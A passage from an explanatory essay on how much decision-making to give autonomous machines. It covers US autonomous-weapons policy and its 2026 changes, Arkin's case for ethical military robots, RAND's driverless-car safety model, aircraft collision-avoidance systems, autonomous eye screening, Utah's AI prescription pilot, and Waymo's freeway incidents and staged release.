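| A drone sent to attack any tank in a valley | Autonomous, because a type of vehicle is not a "specific target group" | Needed twice |
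| A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles while a sailor can stop it | Supervised autonomous, defending a crewed ship against objects | Not needed |
| A base's gun that fires by itself at approaching soldiers | Autonomous, with people as targets | Needed twice |

The second and third weapons may be hard to tell apart in practice. If the column scatters before the drone arrives, its software may not be able to distinguish the column's tanks from any others in the valley.

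The exemption for defensive guns covers only "materiel", meaning equipment, not people. The Pentagon thus distinguishes between objects and human targets, as the Red Cross does, but it asks for extra approval where the Red Cross would impose a ban. Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against objects are also exempt, as are autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, for instance by jamming it. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review.

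Exempt weapons still need testing. Testers must try the hardware and software under realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts, and look for unanticipated behaviour. Whenever the software changes, they must check that its safety features still work. The aim is to minimise failures, but the directive defines this as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. Some such qualification is unavoidable, because a weapon that never fired would make no unintended attacks but would be useless. The directive gives no figure for what is acceptable, and leaves work on minimum thresholds to the under secretary for research and engineering.

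### What changed in 2026

In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces decide what to attack. The document is unpublished, but Bloomberg News obtained a copy and described it in June. A new chapter on the future contrasts current practice, in which a human initiates actions, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop". The chapter adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

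This is a forecast and does not authorise any particular weapon. The doctrine also warns commanders against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and it calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply any. Still, its planners expect to let machines initiate action well beyond the last-resort guns that have long done so.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. An official told NOTUS much the same and cited Directive 3000.09. But the directive does not require a human in the loop, as the Congressional Research Service's account makes clear. The officials may be describing current practice accurately, but the word "critical" leaves room for exceptions, and the practice can change without any change to the policy.

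The policy is also due to change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year after that. AI systems must be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor and correct them. This role is closer to that of a supervisor than of someone who approves each attack, and the memorandum does not repeat the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It also forbids suppliers to keep the power to disable systems that the military depends on. AP reported that the Pentagon was already in a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons.

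The 90 days ended on 3 September. A search in early December 2026 found no new directive, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the policy. The Pentagon may have finished an update without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

CSIS wants the update to define autonomous weapons to include software as well as munitions. Its example is a program that combines reports from many sensors, assigns targets and sends other machines to strike them. The drone that carries out the strike may simply go where the program sends it, so the review needs to cover the program. This follows from the existing definition, which depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. It would also stop an army from avoiding review by moving the choice of target from the drone to a computer at headquarters.

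Michael Horowitz, the analyst who had earlier defended the definition with Scharre, worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official. He told NOTUS that he is not very worried about the update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He also said Congress could pass a law to keep people at the centre of decisions to use force. The Senate's draft defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not define those levels.

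The Pentagon is reorganising to use many more of these machines. On 30 September 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). He said the lesson from Ukraine was the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt", rather than for any one type of drone (MeriTalk, *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*).

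Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that an internal memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. The command's mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, where support looks uncertain, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. Despite its name, the command would not by itself give any weapon more autonomy, because human pilots control many unmanned systems by radio. But it would be a powerful organisation whose success depends on fielding such weapons quickly, which could put pressure on the officials who review them.

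### Whether "appropriate" sets a minimum

Campaigners object that "appropriate" could mean almost anything. The US government replied in a 2018 white paper that the word is flexible on purpose because no single level of human judgement suits every weapon and setting. A ship's gun and a drone over a town need different kinds of supervision, and a rule strict enough for the drone could leave the ship undefended.

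That is a good argument against requiring approval for every shot, but a standard can vary with the circumstances and still have a fixed limit. Drivers must adjust their speed to the conditions and also obey the speed limit. Under a similar Red Cross proposal for autonomous weapons, the permitted time and area would depend on the situation, but nobody could use the weapons to target people.

The directive comes closest to setting a fixed limit when it requires a weapon to finish its attacks within a certain time and area. However, that time and area only have to be "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A drone sent to hunt over a wood for ten minutes complies if it stops on time, and so does one sent to hunt across a province for a week. The rule guards against weapons that exceed their orders, but it doesn't stop commanders from giving orders that are too broad.

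American officials could answer that the law of war already restrains the second commander, who cannot know on Monday which roads civilians will be using on Friday. They are probably right in a case that extreme. But if the drone will search for targets for six hours over farmland with a village at one edge, two conscientious military lawyers might disagree about whether its use is lawful. Under the directive, the answer depends on the judgement of the commander and his advisers. A fixed limit would settle the matter in advance, but it would also forbid some attacks that would have been lawful and harmed no civilians. Much of the disagreement is about whether to trust commanders with cases like this one.

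In practice, the minimum seems to be that a person makes one informed decision to deploy the weapon. A recent understanding between the United States and China is at least as vague. According to the Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz), the US treasury secretary said that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on 19 November 2026 that no major military operation should go ahead on an AI's decision alone. Neither government has explained whether a person would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation.

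A flexible standard also depends on the officials who apply it, and there is some evidence that they lack time and staff. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that helps teach those principles had filled three of its ten posts. The sample was small, some projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. The principles are also guidance, not binding rules. But the directive requires weapons that use AI to follow the department's strategy for responsible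 AI, so the shortage of expertise probably affects its reviews too.

Lawyers are also under pressure to review some weapons faster. In a memo signed in September, Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone weapons, and asked lawyers to finish reviewing each weapon within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Ten days may be plenty for reviewing an interceptor that can attack only small drones, but it would be very little for a weapon that finds and attacks vehicles near a town.

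### Britain and other allies

Britain used to share the American view that existing law was sufficient, but has moved some way from it. In early December 2026, the defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that Britain had joined the UN consensus to prepare a new instrument on autonomous weapons, according to UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*. The talks will consider whether the law needs developing and whether the result should be a binding protocol. Britain has not committed to a ban or even to a binding treaty. Pollard said Britain would use autonomous weapons with "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase as flexible as the American one.

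Other allies' current views are harder to establish. In 2023 many of them, including France, Germany and Japan, endorsed a non-binding American declaration on the responsible military use of AI. No American ally in the CCW blocked the new round of talks, but a government can accept more discussion without wanting a treaty.

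## The view that the machine should decide where it does better

The third view would give each decision to whichever makes fewer deadly mistakes, the person or the machine. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If a machine could drive more safely than people do, a regulator who kept it off the road would be allowing some deaths that it could prevent. Supporters of this view don't claim that machines do everything better, but they argue that keeping a person in charge can also lead to deaths, and that anyone who wants to do so should count them.

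### Soldiers without fear or anger

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whose research the US Army has funded, made the best-known case for applying this view to weapons. His paper *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* argues that robots could eventually behave more ethically on the battlefield than human soldiers. A soldier who fears for his life may shoot at a figure in a doorway before he knows who it is. A robot has no life to protect, so its designers can program it to hold fire until someone shoots at it, and the worst result is a wrecked robot. It also feels no anger when a comrade dies, so it has no reason to take revenge on a village.

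Arkin designed software to go with the argument. Before the robot could fire, a separate component would check the proposed attack against the law of war and the robot's orders, and block it if it violated either. Schneier on Security's *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* quotes him calling this work "very preliminary".

In *Ethical Robots in Warfare*, Arkin says that robots can be better than soldiers at conducting warfare "in certain circumstances", and that they can also be more humane. His argument supports fielding a robot only if it would cause less unlawful harm than soldiers would in the same situation, though it need not be perfect. He has in mind narrow missions, such as clearing a building, in which robots work beside soldiers and don't replace them. He expects the research to take a long time.

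The argument's weak point is that fear and revenge explain only some civilian deaths. Others happen when someone calmly mistakes a farmer for a fighter, and a robot can make that mistake too. Suppose soldiers on a certain kind of mission kill 30 civilians, 10 of them out of panic or anger. A robot would prevent those 10 deaths, but if it killed 12 more civilians through misidentification than the soldiers did, the total would rise to 32. Remote control already removes much of the fear, as Asaro pointed out, so the fair comparison is often with a remote operator who has good software rather than a frightened infantryman.

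If Arkin's conditions were met, though, his opponents would have to rely on arguments like the one from dignity. The philosopher Robert Sparrow supports a ban, but he concedes in *Robots and Respect* that the theoretical case that these weapons are evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed.

### The cost of waiting for a nearly perfect car

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves quantified the same argument for cars in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a report for the American research organisation RAND. They compared two policies: letting companies sell driverless cars once these are 10 percent safer than the average human driver, or making companies wait until the cars are 75 or 90 percent safer.

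They ran the comparison through 500 possible futures. In the short term, early release saved more lives in nearly all of them. In the long term, it never did worse than waiting, and in many cases it saved more than half a million additional lives, according to passages that Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) quotes. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) works through two of the futures:

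| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| First sales | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at first sale | 10 percent better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Nearly perfect by | 2035 | 2040 |
| Share of driving reaches 80 percent | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that the user supplies the assumptions and the model calculates the resulting deaths, so these figures are not forecasts. The assumptions include how fast people switch to driverless cars, how quickly those cars improve, whether owners can upgrade cars they have already bought, how much safer ordinary cars become, and how much more people travel.

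Suppose 40,000 people a year would die in crashes without driverless cars. If the cars do 5 percent of the driving and are 10 percent safer, they prevent about 200 deaths a year. If they do half the driving and are 90 percent safer, they prevent 18,000. Almost all of the benefit comes once the cars are common and much safer, so releasing them early saves many lives only if it brings that period forward.

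In the model, allowing sales earlier saves lives in two ways. People start switching sooner, and the cars improve faster because their software learns from the miles they drive. The second effect depends on the assumption that developers can't make cars nearly perfect without putting large numbers of them on the road. If they could do it by 2023 with simulators and small fleets, the strict policy would delay sales by three years instead of twenty, and far fewer people would die as a result of the delay. Kalra and Groves considered such rapid improvement and thought it implausible.

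Events since then give some reason to doubt them. Driverless taxi companies claim large reductions in severe crashes after running limited fleets in selected cities, far short of mass sales to the public. Zipper (2026), in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, doubts that the evidence proves this claim. Even if the claim is true, the cars learned partly by carrying passengers on public roads, so it doesn't show that companies could have achieved the same reductions with test tracks alone.

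Russ Martin, who represented state highway safety officials, called the RAND analysis "deeply speculative" in Medical Xpress' *Getting self-driving cars on the road soon might save lives* (2017). He noted that there was no agreed way to measure the safety of these cars or compare them with human drivers. A policy with a 10 percent threshold requires both. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse had co-founded a driverless-vehicle company and said this had not influenced the work.

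In *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, her May 2017 testimony to Congress, Kalra said it seemed sensible to allow self-driving cars once they were judged safer than the average human driver. When the RAND study came out in November, she was more cautious. She worried that a crash could cause a backlash and stop the industry, which might lead to more deaths than any other outcome, and she thought the right threshold probably lay somewhere between the two policies. So the study makes a good case against demanding near-perfection but a weaker one for the 10 percent figure.

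### A fighter that pulls itself up

People already let the machine decide in some settings. Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have become disoriented, fixed their attention on a target or blacked out in a hard turn. These crashes account for 75 percent of deaths in the F-16, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Earlier systems only gave a warning, and an unconscious pilot cannot respond to one. Whitcomb and colleagues (2011), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, concluded that any further large reduction in crashes would require a system that could take control.

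According to Air Combat Command, the resulting system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. When a crash is imminent, it prompts the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it into a climb at five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot.

Its designers had to satisfy three rules, which Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists in order of priority:

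1. **Do no harm.** The system must not lose control of the aircraft, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. **Do not interfere.** It must stay in the background while the pilot flies low, fights or keeps close formation.
3. **Prevent collisions.** It must steer the aircraft away from the ground.

Preventing collisions comes last because fighter pilots often fly near the ground on purpose, and a sudden climb in close formation could cause a crash. Pilots would also stop trusting a system that kept interrupting them. To avoid false alarms, the designers therefore accepted that the system might miss some crashes.

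Engineers tested an early version in 1998 in more than 350 manoeuvres, including dives at mountainsides. The Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in September 2014, and it saved two pilots within four months, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Two other pilots died in ground collisions at the end of that year, when installation had barely started. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* now credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft.

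That is the manufacturer's own count, but some of the rescues are hard to dispute. The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16’s Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016) describes a student who blacked out after a turn that reached 8.4 times the force of gravity. His aircraft entered a steep descent, and the system pulled it out while he was unconscious.

### When the machine and the controller disagree

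TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and chooses a manoeuvre for the pilot to fly. About 25 seconds before a possible collision, it issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to climb or descend, according to MiGFlug's *The Machine That Overrules the Pilot*. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other an instruction to descend.

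On 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a DHL freighter approached each other above the German town of Überlingen. TCAS, the automatic collision-avoidance system, instructed the Russian crew to climb, but a Swiss air traffic controller told them to descend. They followed the controller. The freighter's crew also descended, as TCAS had instructed them, and the aircraft collided. All 71 people on the two aircraft died, 52 of them children. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* reports that German investigators found the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had obeyed TCAS.

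The Russian crew had no clear rule to follow when TCAS and the controller gave conflicting instructions. DW reported that European officials insisted pilots had to follow TCAS, while Russian officials expected them to weigh both instructions and decide for themselves. An official quoted in AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008) said that no international standard covered such a conflict. Pilots from several European airlines told Learmount, a journalist at Flight International, that they would probably have obeyed the controller too, even though they knew their own procedures required them to follow TCAS.

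A similar collision had nearly happened in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people on board received correct TCAS instructions but a trainee controller gave one crew a conflicting order. The aircraft missed each other by about 35 feet, according to Albright's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*. In November 2003 the UN's aviation body, ICAO, changed its rules so that a TCAS resolution advisory takes precedence over a controller's instruction.

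The main reason for this rule is coordination. If one pilot uses his own judgement, he may turn the other pilot's correct manoeuvre into a fatal one. Even a pilot whose judgement is usually as good as the machine's should therefore obey, because the other crew is relying on him to do so. *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), which Europe's air traffic organisation, EUROCONTROL, prepared just before the collision, describes five incidents in which crews responded badly to an advisory and made things more dangerous, and two in which an accurate response greatly improved safety. Seven chosen incidents can't establish how often the system is right, but they show how crews can make it ineffective by not following its advisories accurately.

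TCAS had flaws too. Engineers later improved its ability to reverse an instruction partway through, which matters if the other aircraft does the wrong thing, but pilots still had to follow its instructions.

### An eye test without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. Doctors can prevent most of the vision loss if they find the damage early, but many patients never see an eye specialist. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina in an ordinary clinic. No doctor reviews the images before the patient gets a result. If the software detects more than mild disease, the clinic refers the patient to a specialist.

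Abràmoff and colleagues reported the trial behind that decision in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at primary care clinics, none of whom had a history of the eye disease. Clinic staff took photographs for the software after standard training. Certified photographers also took wider images and detailed scans, which experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded. The researchers compared the software's results with these grades and had set the accuracy it needed in advance:

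| Measure | Threshold | Result | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of diseased patients it detects) | 85 percent | 87.2 percent | 81.8 to 91.2 |
| Specificity (share of other patients it clears) | 82.5 percent | 90.7 percent | 88.3 to 92.7 |

About 24 percent of the participants had the disease. At that rate, among 1,000 patients with usable photographs, the software would correctly refer about 207, miss 31 and refer 71 who didn't need it. The confidence interval for sensitivity extends below 85 percent, so the software's true sensitivity may fall slightly short of the threshold.

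The trial measured the software against a very good standard but did not compare it with doctors doing the same job, so it doesn't show that the software beats an eye specialist. The stronger argument is that many patients would otherwise have no examination. In a randomised trial among young people with diabetes, autonomous screening raised the share who completed the examination to 100 percent, according to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*. A test that misses 13 percent of cases is much better than no test, as long as patients who get a negative result come back for their next test.

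*Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials of one of the newer systems in more than 1,200 patients, though several of the researchers work for the company that makes it.

### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah is trying something similar with prescriptions. In January 2026, the state announced a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic would renew them, the first such programme approved by a US state, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The software covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Utah agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against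 Doctronic if the company follows a contract that includes safety and privacy protections.

The software in Utah's prescribing pilot can only issue 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of drugs that a licensed provider has already prescribed, TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reported. The pilot excludes high-risk drugs, and the software must pass uncertain cases to a clinician, according to Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026). Doctors also check its work for the first 250 patients.

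In August 2026 that first phase was still running, so the software was not yet acting alone. It had recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and Doctronic's doctors agreed with those recommendations 91 percent of the time, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Out of every 100 requests, then, it recommended six or seven renewals that a doctor would not have approved.

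The agreement rate doesn't show whether those disagreements were serious errors or differences of opinion. The sample was small, the company's own doctors did the checking, and the figures don't show whether patients stayed healthy. The state has begun an independent review. In its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also considered whether to require access to each patient's existing health record, which could reveal, for instance, a new illness that the patient forgot to mention.

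### Why people accepted these machines

The fighter system, TCAS and the eye test each do one narrow task. People can check whether they do it well, because it's clear whether an aircraft hit the ground, and experts can grade a photograph again. In each case, no better-placed person is available to decide. The pilot may be unconscious, the two crews have 25 seconds, and the clinic has no eye specialist.

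These cases are also alike in that a false alarm usually does little damage, which helps to explain why they caused less concern than autonomous weapons. The fighter climbs when it didn't need to, the airliner changes height, or a healthy patient makes an unnecessary trip to a specialist. With a weapon, a false alarm can kill the person wrongly identified as a target.

A ship's gun has most of these features, because its task is narrow and the crew has only seconds to react, though a false alarm could lead it to shoot down a friendly aircraft. A drone that hunts for fighters in a village has almost none of them. Its task requires judging what people are doing, there may be time to ask an officer, and it may be impossible to find out afterward who was killed. A driverless taxi falls in between. It has to make many kinds of decisions, but it often has no time to ask for help, and companies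 can count its crashes. Utah's software has a narrow task, but a doctor could do it instead, and so far the state has measured the software's agreement with doctors rather than its effect on patients' health.

The cases also suggest that a machine should decide only where it does better than a person who has it as an adviser, not just better than an unaided person. Engineers had already tried warnings in the F-16, and pilots still died. At Überlingen, a crew that had good advice and was free to reject it did worse than if they had obeyed. Supporters of autonomous weapons would need similar evidence that a machine acting alone does better than an officer with the same software.

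### If safer driving means more driving

Cars that are safer per mile can still cause more deaths if people drive enough extra miles. If every car became 10 percent safer, an 11 percent rise in driving would cancel the benefit. If cars became 50 percent safer, driving would have to double to cancel it, and if they became 90 percent safer, driving would have to increase tenfold.

Some increase in travel is likely. In her testimony, Kalra cited estimates that a shared driverless car could cost 30 to 90 percent less per mile than owning a car or taking an ordinary taxi. People who can't drive because of their age or a disability could also travel much more. The RAND model includes extra travel as an input, so this objection doesn't refute it. The objection matters most for the early release of cars that are only slightly better than people.

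Extra travel also has benefits, however. It may let a woman of 85 visit her friends again, and she is probably safer as a passenger than at the wheel. The losers are people who bear the added risk, traffic and pollution without making any of the trips. Safety advocates made a related complaint in Streetsblog's *Advocates Call On Congress to Put the Brakes On Reckless Autonomous Vehicle* (2023), that driverless cars could draw money away from proven measures such as safer road design. The best answer is to judge a policy by the total harm it causes and compare it with what else the money could buy.

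The same arithmetic applies to weapons. In the earlier example, 1,000 strikes killed 20 civilians when drones acted alone and 30 when officers approved the strikes. If autonomy made strikes so cheap and easy that the army carried out 1,500, the drones acting alone would also kill 30.

### Better on average, worse for some

An average can also hide who is harmed. Suppose human drivers kill 80 car occupants and 20 cyclists in a city each year, and driverless cars would kill 50 occupants and 30 cyclists. Total deaths would fall by a fifth, but cyclists, who gain nothing from the new cars, would be 50% more likely to die. In *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020), Goodall cites the philosopher Patrick Lin's argument that society might reject such a trade even though it saves lives overall. The safety engineer Philip Koopman similarly treats reducing total harm as only the starting point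 in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*

Careful drivers could be worse off too. According to Kalra's testimony, alcohol is a factor in 29 percent of fatal crashes. If drunk drivers cover few of the miles and those crashes would not have happened without alcohol, sober drivers have a fatal crash rate about 29 percent below the average. A car that is 10 percent safer than average would then be about a quarter more dangerous than a sober driver. It would save lives if drunk people used it, but deaths would rise if its only users were sober.

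Trials of medical software often have too few patients to show whether it works equally well for different groups. In the eye-disease trial, 28.6 percent of participants were African American. If they had the disease at the same rate as the other participants, only about 57 of them had it, and an estimate of the software's sensitivity for that group would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. The software could do noticeably worse for them without the trial detecting it.

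Regulators can require results for each group that might be worse off, and refuse approval if any group's risk rises. The strictest supporters of this third view would object, because in the cycling example that rule blocks a car that would save 20 lives a year. But designers usually have other options. If the cars are bad at detecting cyclists, the company can improve them, or keep them off streets with many cyclists until it has.

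## The view that autonomy should be released in stages, and why designers hold back

Most developers of autonomous systems defend the fourth view, that a machine should be allowed to do more as evidence of its safety comes in. Keeping a car off certain streets until it improves is a small example. Unlike Asaro and Heyns, these developers set no permanent limit on what a machine may do. They are closer to people who would let the machine decide wherever it does better than a person, but they stress how little anyone knows about a new machine's performance before it starts work.

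Some military officers take a similar view of targeting. AP reported that Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said he could see a future in which AI determines what targets to hit, but that people would need confidence that it would use violence only where they intended.

### From the test track to the public road

A typical staged release goes like this:

1. Designers choose a limited operating domain, such as mapped city streets in fair weather.
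2. They test the system there with a person ready to take over.
3. They write a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.
4. They release it in a few places or to a few users.
5. They monitor what it does.
6. They widen the domain if the results are good, and withdraw the system from some or all of it if something fails.

Testing with a supervisor has its own dangers. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver at the wheel.

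A safety case is useful partly because engineers can use it to decide what to monitor later. For example, the case for driverless cars on freeways might rest on ten claims, including that the cars recognise closed lanes, give way to police and can pull over if a sensor fails. If monitoring shows that the cars don't recognise closed lanes, the case fails, even if the other nine claims are true and the cars have hardly ever crashed.

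Staged release works best when people can detect mistakes, survive them and correct them. A taxi company can restrict its cars within a day of finding a fault. An army can also withdraw a faulty drone, but if it discovers the fault because the drone attacked a village, the villagers have already been harmed.

### Waymo's freeway rides

Alphabet's Waymo runs driverless taxis in 15 American cities. Its expansion process includes closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). It also admits passengers gradually. In September 2026 it was opening its service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa to some of the tens of thousands who had signed up, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026).

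Freeways are a separate stage. Waymo had been testing its cars on California freeways since at least August 2024 and opened those routes to passengers in November 2025, according to UA.News' *California bans Waymo from freeway trips*.

Starting in Phoenix in April 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones on six occasions, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the federal road-safety regulator. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. The next day, Waymo restricted freeway driving again until it could find and fix the causes.

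In June Waymo recalled all 3,871 of its cars that could drive on freeways without a driver. Because Waymo owned the cars, the recall amounted to a software update, which it completed between 16 and 29 June. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them higher priority relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also arranged for remote staff to give more help if a car entered a zone anyway. After simulation and testing, it resumed passenger trips on freeways on 29 July, starting in Phoenix, according to *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix*.

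The fix lasted just over three months. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026). On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". The order covered only California, but Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere. It continued testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel (Kelety, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026).

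This is partly a success for staged release. The company and the regulator withdrew only the permission that had proved unsafe, so the taxis kept running on city streets. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions, but that may have been partly luck. A passenger, Elliot Slade, said his taxi sped up in a construction zone in May while police chased it, and he thought he and his fiancée were going to die, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

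The monitoring worked better than the repairs. Waymo's April measures did not prevent the incidents in May, nor did its June update prevent those in November. In the summer, the company itself judged when its cars were ready to return, but after the November ban it also has to convince the DMV.

A limited operating domain can also create a hazard at its boundary. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge, although the car was not qualified for freeways. It stopped in the right-hand lane, where there was no shoulder. A little over two minutes later, an SUV tried to get around it and hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. On a freeway, stopping may be among the most dangerous things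 a car can do when it reaches the limit of its operating domain, even though it is often the safest response elsewhere.

### Tesla's supervised route

Unlike Waymo, which runs cars without a driver but restricts where they go, Tesla sells its customers level 2 software that works on most roads but needs a driver watching at all times. Tesla can therefore collect experience from a much wider range of roads than any taxi service covers.

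But this experience comes from the software and a human driver working together. Suppose the software alone would cause a crash every 100,000 miles, and drivers prevent 95 percent of those crashes. The record would then show one crash every two million miles, and Tesla could infer little from that about what would happen without the drivers. To find out, it needs to know how often they intervened and what would have happened if they hadn't.

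Tesla has also started a taxi service in Austin, Texas, but outsiders can learn little from its record because the company redacts most of the important details in its crash reports. It reported two injury crashes there in July 2025 and none from August until Understanding AI reviewed the reports in 2026. A company that wants the public to accept each new stage based on evidence has to let others see that evidence. Federal regulators opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab taxi one day after the vehicle's launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), though an investigation is not a finding of fault.

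### Why designers hold back

Designers have several reasons to grant their systems less autonomy than the systems could exercise. The most basic is that designers cannot fully specify what they want. In the 2026 construction incidents, Waymo's software gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Its designers wanted the car to avoid every hazard, but they had to rank hazards for cases where it could not avoid them all.

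Even a sensible rule for what to do after a crash can cause serious harm. In San Francisco in 2023, another vehicle hit a woman and threw her in front of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, but she ended up underneath it. It should have stayed where it was, but it pulled over to the side of the road and dragged her about 20 feet. In Arizona in November 2025, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which braked but ran over his foot. The Waymo should then have moved, but it stayed on his foot for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted it off. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo's engineers may have made their software more reluctant to move after a crash because of what happened to Cruise.

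Tests also miss rare situations. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of a 40-mph road. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 cars and tightened its weather limits while engineers worked on a permanent fix, as The Next Web reported in *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026). Waymo's cars have also had trouble with a power cut, the traffic around a fireworks display, and stopped school buses with flashing lights.

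A small release will reveal common faults but probably not rare ones. If 20 cars each drive 100 miles a day for 30 days, they cover 60,000 miles. A fault that appears on average once in a million miles has only about a 6 percent chance of showing up in that time. With 1,000 cars, a company would expect to see it three times in the same month. Some faults will appear only after the company has put many cars on the road, so monitoring has to continue long after the first release.

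It can be hard to explain why a system did something, which makes it hard to know whether a repair will work. In one crash report, a Waymo car started to move, then stopped and turned on its hazard lights before another vehicle hit it from behind. The company gave no reason for the car's behaviour, though it may have known one. Software that learns from examples often has no single written rule that engineers can find and correct, so they may prevent a repeat of one incident but leave the car vulnerable to a slightly different one.

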